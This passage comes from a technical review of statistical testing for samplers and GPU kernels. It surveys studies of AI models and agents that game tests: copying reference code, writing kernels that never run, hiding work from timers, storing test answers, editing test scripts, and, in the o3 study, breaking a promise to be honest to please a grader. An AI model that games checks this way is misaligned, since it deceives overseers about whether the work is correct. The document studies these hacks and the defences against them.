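Gandy and Scott's procedure, described in the section on samplers, also repeats tests, but it fixes the limits for every round in advance. By default, their software allows one false rejection in 100,000, runs up to seven rounds, and uses four times as many draws from the second round on. A program passes in the first round only if its p-value is above about 0.15, compared with 0.01 in the earlier example. For the loaded die, this raises the upper limit on the test's power from 75 to 96 per cent. But testing a correct sampler takes 68.5 per cent more computation on average than a single round. In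 one simulation with similar computing time, the sequential version of their rank test caught a faulty sampler 55 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for the single-round version.

A tester who adds draws in batches and decides after each one whether to stop also needs limits of this kind. *Sequential Implementation of Monte Carlo Tests with Uniformly Bounded Resampling Risk* criticises an earlier procedure whose error bound did not hold because it ignored these repeated decisions.

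Developers rerun the same tests after every change to the code. If each run rejects a correct program 1 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one false rejection in 100 runs is 63 per cent. The tester can instead limit the total chance of a false rejection across all runs and allot run *i* the fraction 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)) of that limit. The fractions are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and their sum stays below 1 however many runs there are. With a total limit of 1 per cent, the hundredth run may reject a correct program about once in a million times, so it needs the larger sample of about 30,000 rolls given in the section on samplers.

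Each run's share has to cover all the random tests in the suite. *pytest-familywise* (2026), which describes a tool for Python test suites, discusses two ways to divide that share. The Bonferroni method gives every test an equal part. Holm's method starts with the same limit for the smallest p-value and relaxes it after each rejection, which helps a developer find more of the failing tests. If one failure is enough to reject the program, the two methods always give the same verdict.

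### What less feedback costs

Withholding feedback also makes it harder for an honest agent to fix its mistakes. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 problems from a programming contest. Models started from programs that a judge had already scored on hidden tests, and revised each one up to eight times. These are the average best scores out of 100 for one of the two models, GPT-OSS-120B.

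| What the model saw | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its previous code only | 89.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| The judge's verdict and score | 94.3 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Another model's verdict and diagnosis | 95.4 | 89.2 | 39.1 |

Feedback from the hidden tests added 4 to 7 points. A written diagnosis from another model, Arbiter, helped more, although some of that gain may come from the extra computation. Arbiter is given the problem and the program and can run its own tests, but it has no access to the hidden tests, so its advice can't reveal them.

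Deng and colleagues also tried both kinds of feedback on the problems from the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, which allows 50 submissions per problem. The expected score was 385 points with Arbiter and 335 with the judge's feedback, and a gold medal required 361. In a separate test, Arbiter's verdicts were correct about 87 per cent of the time, which is accurate enough for debugging but not for accepting programs.

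*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives the agent no verdicts during 20 successive requests on the same code. After each request, the agent has to decide for itself whether the code is right. Hidden tests without verdicts reveal nothing to the agent, but it may build later features on a mistake that no test result pointed out.

Kernel testers rarely need to be this strict, because they can easily generate new random inputs. They can show the agent a failing input, the correct output and the size of every error, then never use that input again. Only tests that are hard to replace, such as handwritten cases, have to stay hidden until the final run.

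## What agents did when trained or scored on such tests

Several groups have trained models on tests like these, or let agents compete on them, and reported the hacks they found. Most of the hacks recorded during training did not exploit the numerical tolerance.

### Training models to write kernels

*Kevin* (Baronio, Marsella and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on 180 KernelBench tasks to train a model to write CUDA kernels. A correct kernel scored 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, and an incorrect one scored zero. In early experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model often copied the PyTorch reference, inherited its code, or wrote a broken kernel that fell back on PyTorch. These programs return correct outputs, so the numerical oracle correctly accepted them.

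The researchers responded with text rules that gave no credit to any answer containing PyTorch's neural-network functions or certain Python keywords that the other two tricks require. These rules are easy to apply, but they reject legitimate code that uses those words.

They also switched to a stronger base model, because a model most easily comes to rely on hacks when it can't earn reward honestly. For each task, the training method takes 16 answers, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If 15 answers fail and one copies the reference, the copy scores √15, or about 3.9, however small its reward was. If eight answers pass with equal rewards and the other eight fail, each passing answer scores 1.

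Of the faults Baronio and colleagues describe, only the reused memory discussed under differential testing let wrong outputs pass, and it does so at any tolerance.

Their reward also had no upper limit on speedup, so a single fake could distort the comparison between kernels. Suppose one of 16 kernels is a fake with a 283-fold speedup, like the degenerate softmax in the first section, seven are correct and as fast as PyTorch, and eight fail. The average reward is then about 18, while the correct kernels get only 1.3 each. Because they fall so far below the average, training would make the correct kernels less likely, almost as strongly as the failures.

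Two later studies limit this effect. *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) caps the counted speedup at 3, so in the same example the fake earns a reward of 4, the correct kernels earn 2 and the average is about 1.1. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) passes the reward through a curve that never exceeds 1, and a correct kernel that only matches the baseline earns 0.55. A fake still passes under either rule, but correct kernels stay well above the average reward.

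Liu and colleagues also measured the effect of a check against hacking. An earlier model, AutoTriton, was trained with a rule that gave no reward to answers without the marker that declares a Triton kernel. A model can satisfy that rule by writing a kernel and never calling it, and about 10 per cent of AutoTriton's answers to single-operation tasks were still hacks. Liu and colleagues instead record which Triton kernels the GPU runs, and reject any program that runs none.

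An 8-billion-parameter model was trained with and without this check, and both versions were scored with it. For the version trained without it, the share of kernels that were correct and at least as fast as PyTorch stopped improving after about 50 steps. As a larger model trained with the check, the share of hacks on tasks that combine several operations fell from about 20 to about 3 per cent.

The check requires only that some kernel runs. In one example, the output was correct, but the model's kernel handled only a final summation that took 0.014 per cent of the GPU time, and PyTorch did the rest. Liu and colleagues therefore added a reward for the share of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels.

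Tehrani and colleagues used two defences when they trained GPT-5 to write Triton kernels. A reachability analysis checked whether the code in each program could ever run, and a second language model judged whether the program was a hack. After training, GPT-5 wrote a correct kernel on its first attempt for 77.0 per cent of problems, up from 43.7. It beat PyTorch's compiler on 21.8 per cent, up from 14.8.

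All these defences check where the output comes from rather than whether its values are right, although a model judge may detect some wrong values. The 3 per cent that Liu and colleagues report would not include a kernel like the hinge loss with its targets on the wrong axis, because that kernel runs and its output passes. The training studies therefore give little evidence about how often wrong values earned a reward.

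The tolerance clearly mattered in NVIDIA's benchmark, where the most common hack was lower-precision arithmetic. But even there, Lin and colleagues describe three main families of exploit: hiding work from the timer, storing results between timed runs and altering the test environment.

### Held-out tests and models that read the code

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave three coding agents 154 hard programming problems, with test cases and a test script that the agents could edit. They held back a random 30 per cent of each problem's test cases, up to ten. On the 145 problems with a clear right answer, eight submissions passed the visible tests using stored answers or heuristics that did not solve the problem in general. The held-out tests detected five of the eight.

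Four honest attempts also failed one held-out test each. These are false alarms when counting hacks, but some of the programs had missed an edge case, and a tester who wants correct programs should reject those anyway.

Language models that read the code did better. Gabor and colleagues tested several as judges on 308 submissions, including 12 confirmed hacks. On the clear problems, GPT-4.1 made no known errors, and GPT-5's only known error was a false alarm. However, people mainly reviewed submissions that an automatic method had flagged, so these figures would not include a hack that every method missed.

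The hidden inputs in KernelBench-Verified were far more useful than those in *EvilGenie*, catching kernels on at least 29 of 250 tasks. The difference lies in how the researchers chose the hidden cases. *EvilGenie* drew its hidden cases at random from the same collection as the visible ones. Such cases catch a program that has stored the visible answers, but they miss any error that the collection doesn't test for, which is how the three heuristics passed.

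KernelBench-Verified caught the ReLU kernel that returns its input by changing the sign or scale of the inputs. Held-out cases therefore need to differ in kind from the visible ones. The optional extra distributions that Stanford Scaling Intelligence added to KernelBench can provide such cases.

*EvilGenie* also shows that an oracle that is too strict can provoke hacks. On nine problems, the tests either accepted only one of several valid outputs or broke the problem's own rules. The three agents stored test answers on four, three and two of these, compared with one, three and none of the 145 clear problems. When a test rejects correct programs, storing the answers may be the only way to pass. Exact comparison can likewise reject correct samplers and floating-point programs. The difference between the two groups of problems is large, but nine problems are too few for a reliable rate.

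In a benchmark for speeding up real software, Shetty and Jain (2025) had GPT-5 compare each agent's change with an expert's, using a written rubric and a majority vote over several runs. On average, it classed about 30 per cent of attempts as hacks. Hacks that passed the correctness tests made up 18 per cent of all attempts. Some stored earlier results or fitted the code to the test inputs, and others deleted features. The researchers tuned the judge by checking hundreds of flagged cases by hand, which helps reduce false alarms but doesn't reveal hacks that it missed.

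Hacks became rarer in that benchmark as the required speedup rose, because most were crude. A higher speedup requirement won't reliably reduce hacks in kernels, where the most degenerate programs are often the fastest.

### Attacking the tests in order to repair them

A tester can also have one model look for hacks and another repair the tests. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) first measured the problem on 1,968 tasks in which agents work at a command line. Three leading models were told to pass the tests without solving the task, and had no access to the test code. They succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. A language model separated the hacks from honest solutions, and the researchers found no false alarms in the first 49 hacked tasks they checked.

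The repair loop has three roles. An attacker tries to pass the test without doing the work, a fixer changes the test to block the attack, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. The loop discards any repair that fails the solver's check. All three roles ran on Gemini 3 Flash, but the attacker could read the test code. The researchers then attacked the repaired tests with stronger models that could not read the code.

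| Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without hints | 61% | 0% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without hints | 39% | 17% |

The zeros for KernelBench are limited evidence because Zhong and colleagues evaluated the repaired test mainly on one task, a square matrix product. They did so because all the tasks share the same checking code, but inputs and output sizes differ between tasks. For example, a kernel that returns zeros fails on a matrix product of ordinary numbers but passes on the softmax task. The tasks also shared only general repairs to the checking code, such as protecting the timer. The results are good evidence that the loop can secure a test script, but little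 evidence about tolerances or test inputs.

According to the paper, honest solutions still passed as often as before. But on KernelBench the researchers had replaced the solver with the reference solution to save time, and one repair silently blocked PyTorch's function for compiling CUDA code. Baronio and colleagues tell their model to write kernels with that function, so the repair would reject those kernels even when they are correct. A solver needs to try several correct programs that work in different ways.

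In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models to write wrong fixes that would pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4 per cent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8 per cent, so the rate depends on the model as well as on the tests. Rajan confirmed each success by running the fix beside the correct one. Without that comparison, Claude Sonnet 4's rate would have been 28.6 per cent, because on three tasks the only supposedly wrong fixes that passed were correct.

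A model then wrote new tests to block the wrong fixes. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the correct fix. Another model judged whether each new test would block its target. Rajan could check 61 of its positive verdicts by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. Even after Rajan discarded tests that failed on the correct fix, 16 of 42 verdicts were wrong. In one run, the judge marked seven of eight weak tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

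This is consistent with the good results in *EvilGenie*, where the judges only had to recognise a hack by reading it. Predicting what a test will do is a different task, and a tester can instead run the test on a correct program and on the hack. Rajan's later repairs, which required both runs, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set.

*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, by Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, describes a defence that ran during public kernel-writing competitions. It combines fixed rules, a check for running times that the hardware could not achieve, and a language model used to detect new hacks. The system turns the model's high-confidence findings into rules that take little compute to apply. Hacked submissions fell from 3.45 per cent of 141,800 to 0.37 per cent of 40,998.

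The defence did not stop every hack, as 152 hacked submissions remained. The hack rate may have fallen because participants cheated less or because they hid it better, since the count can include only hacks that someone recognised. The two rates also don't show how many legitimate kernels the system rejected.

### Samplers, simulations and scientific code

Nearly all measurements of agents exploiting loose numerical tests concern GPU kernels. No study cited here measures how often agents exploit tests of samplers or simulations. The case for the statistical defences in earlier sections therefore rests on calculated error rates, with almost no evidence from agents trying to pass the tests.

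Rajan's audit contains individual cases. SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, includes agent runs that its developers kept for training because the submitted code had passed the tests. In one run, the program checked for the random numbers that the test's seeds produce and returned answers from a stored table. A fresh seed for each test would have exposed the lookup. In another training set, a program that was supposed to pick a random subset of a stream returned the first items in their original order when given the example from the task description.

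A third program, a rejection sampler, passed a test in the public benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 even though it gave wrong draws for skewed distributions. The test sampled only from a standard normal, which is symmetric, so more draws from it would not have revealed the fault. Language models made the final verdicts on these cases, and an executed comparison supported each verdict.

Rajan also tested the graders of a benchmark for scientific work, in which agents submit results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. An agent with an hour per task tried to fool the graders without solving the tasks, but did not succeed on any of the 61 it finished. Rajan then damaged correct outputs in known ways, for example by scaling them, adding noise or replacing values with NaN. Of 40 graders, 35 accepted no output that was clearly wrong beyond their stated precision.

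The other five tests accepted damaged outputs. One accepted a map whose values were all 1.34 times too large. Another accepted NaN in place of the requested locations, because it checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table. The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and failed on all four, so a failed attack is weak evidence that a tolerance is tight. Damaging a correct output takes little computing and no language model, so a tester can do it for every task.

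### Effects on the trained model

Wrong programs that pass the tests raise a model's score during training, which could teach the model to write more of them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested this with a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model and 250 short Python tasks. Zhang rewarded one version of the model using the tasks' original tests, about three per task, and the other using about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five seeds.

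The version trained on the weaker tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the version trained on the stricter tests. On new tasks, it did only 0.20 points worse, and the gap was below 0.75 points with 95 per cent confidence. The share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests stayed flat during training and did not grow when training ran twice as long.

Zhang examined all 2,821 of those programs and classed 47.6 per cent as genuinely wrong. Most of the others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or time limits. The untrained models already produced most of the same kinds of wrong output, which suggests that training with the weak tests selected existing mistakes rather than introducing new ones.

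A tester can find tasks with weak tests before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the untrained model and checked which passed the original tests but failed the stricter ones. On tasks where at least one did, 45.9 per cent of the programs later rewarded in training failed the stricter tests, compared with 2.1 per cent on the remaining tasks.

The small effect on ability may not carry over to kernels. In Zhang's study, right programs and wrong ones that passed received the same reward, so training favored the wrong ones over right ones only when every passing answer in a group was wrong. This happened in about 12 per cent of the groups with at least one passing answer. When speed is rewarded, a kernel that skips work gets a higher reward than a correct one. The early plateau that Liu and colleagues saw without their check fits this explanation, although the hacks they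 found were mostly of a different kind. Zhang's models were also far smaller than the ones companies now train.

A model's general behaviour could change even if its ability doesn't. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models act on what they believe a grader rewards when their developers or users want something else. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents that made opposite claims about the grader's preferences, then compared the copies' behaviour.

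They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. In one coding task, the model could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9 per cent when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively.

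This run doesn't show that weak tests caused the change, because there was no matching run with stronger tests. In a second experiment, which is closer to the question, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights, with a version trained to cheat tests. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points and the cheating version's by 86.

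That version had learned to cheat deliberately, whereas the wrong programs in Zhang's study looked like honest attempts. A test script that an agent can knowingly cheat may therefore change a model more than a loose tolerance that accepts ordinary mistakes, but neither study compares the two directly.
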